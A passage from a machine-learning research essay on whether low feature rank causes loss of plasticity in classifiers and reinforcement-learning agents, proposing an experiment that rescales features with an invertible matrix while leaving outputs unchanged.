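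Several of these remedies work at least as well as rewarding high rank directly. Rank could still matter, because a method can raise it without aiming to. Prakash and colleagues found that L2 and continual backpropagation, like their own method, preserved a broad range of Hessian eigenvalues when they preserved plasticity. Raising feature rank, however, has failed to protect classifiers, and classifiers have stayed plastic while their feature rank fell. A moderately low feature rank is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of plasticity loss in classifiers. There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, and it doesn't rule out that an extreme collapse is harmful in itself.

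### An experiment that changes only the rank

It is possible to change the effective rank of a network's features without changing its outputs. Let Φ be the feature matrix and *w* the final layer's weights, so the outputs are *Φw*. Insert a fixed, invertible matrix *A* after the last hidden layer, and replace *w* with *A⁻¹w*. The final layer now receives the features *ΦA*, but its outputs are

*ΦA · A⁻¹w = Φw*,

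exactly as before. An experiment could use this as follows:

1. Train an agent on a sequence of games until it learns new ones more slowly than a fresh network does.
2. At the next switch, collect states from the new game and compute their features.
3. Make two copies of the agent. In one, choose *A* so that the singular values of *ΦA* are more even, and scale *A* so that the sum of their squares doesn't change.
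4. Train both copies and a fresh network on the new game, with new optimisers and many random seeds.

The two copies have the same dead units, the same earlier weights and the same behaviour at the start, so neither begins with an advantage in exploration. The earlier layers even receive the same first gradient, because the derivative of the outputs with respect to the original features is still *w*. The kernel changes from *ΦΦᵀ + N₀* to

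*ΦAAᵀΦᵀ + N₀*,

so only the final layer's part is different.

In the two-state example, the eigenvalues of *ΦΦᵀ* are about 3.81 and 0.0026. Making them equal while preserving their sum sets both to about 1.9. If only the final layer trains, with a learning rate of 0.25, one step then removes nearly half the error in every direction. Without the change, halving the error in the slow direction takes about 1,000 steps. The benefit could be much smaller in a full network, since the earlier layers may already be able to separate the states. The experiment would measure how much of the benefit remains in that case.

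An invertible matrix can't restore a direction that has vanished, so this test couldn't restore plasticity in an agent whose units are all dead. Researchers should therefore also lower the rank in copies of a healthy network. They could use *A* to shrink all but 100, 30, 10 or 3 directions to a thousandth of their size, without killing any units. If lower rank always reduces plasticity, learning should slow with each reduction. If only an extreme collapse matters, learning should slow only in the copies with the fewest full-size directions. If low rank is only a symptom, all the copies should learn equally fast.

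Adam could confound the comparison because it rescales the step for each weight, so it would partly undo some choices of *A* and could respond to others for reasons unrelated to rank. Also running the test with plain gradient descent would reveal this, as would a control in which *A* is a random rotation, which leaves the singular values unchanged. The runs should not use an L2 or other penalty on weight size, because the new final weights *A⁻¹w* can be large.

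Researchers should test the agent on random probe targets as well as on the new game, to separate a general loss of plasticity from negative transfer. The same method works at earlier hidden layers, where the next layer's incoming weights can absorb *A⁻¹*, so researchers could find out whether rank matters more in those layers than in the last hidden layer.
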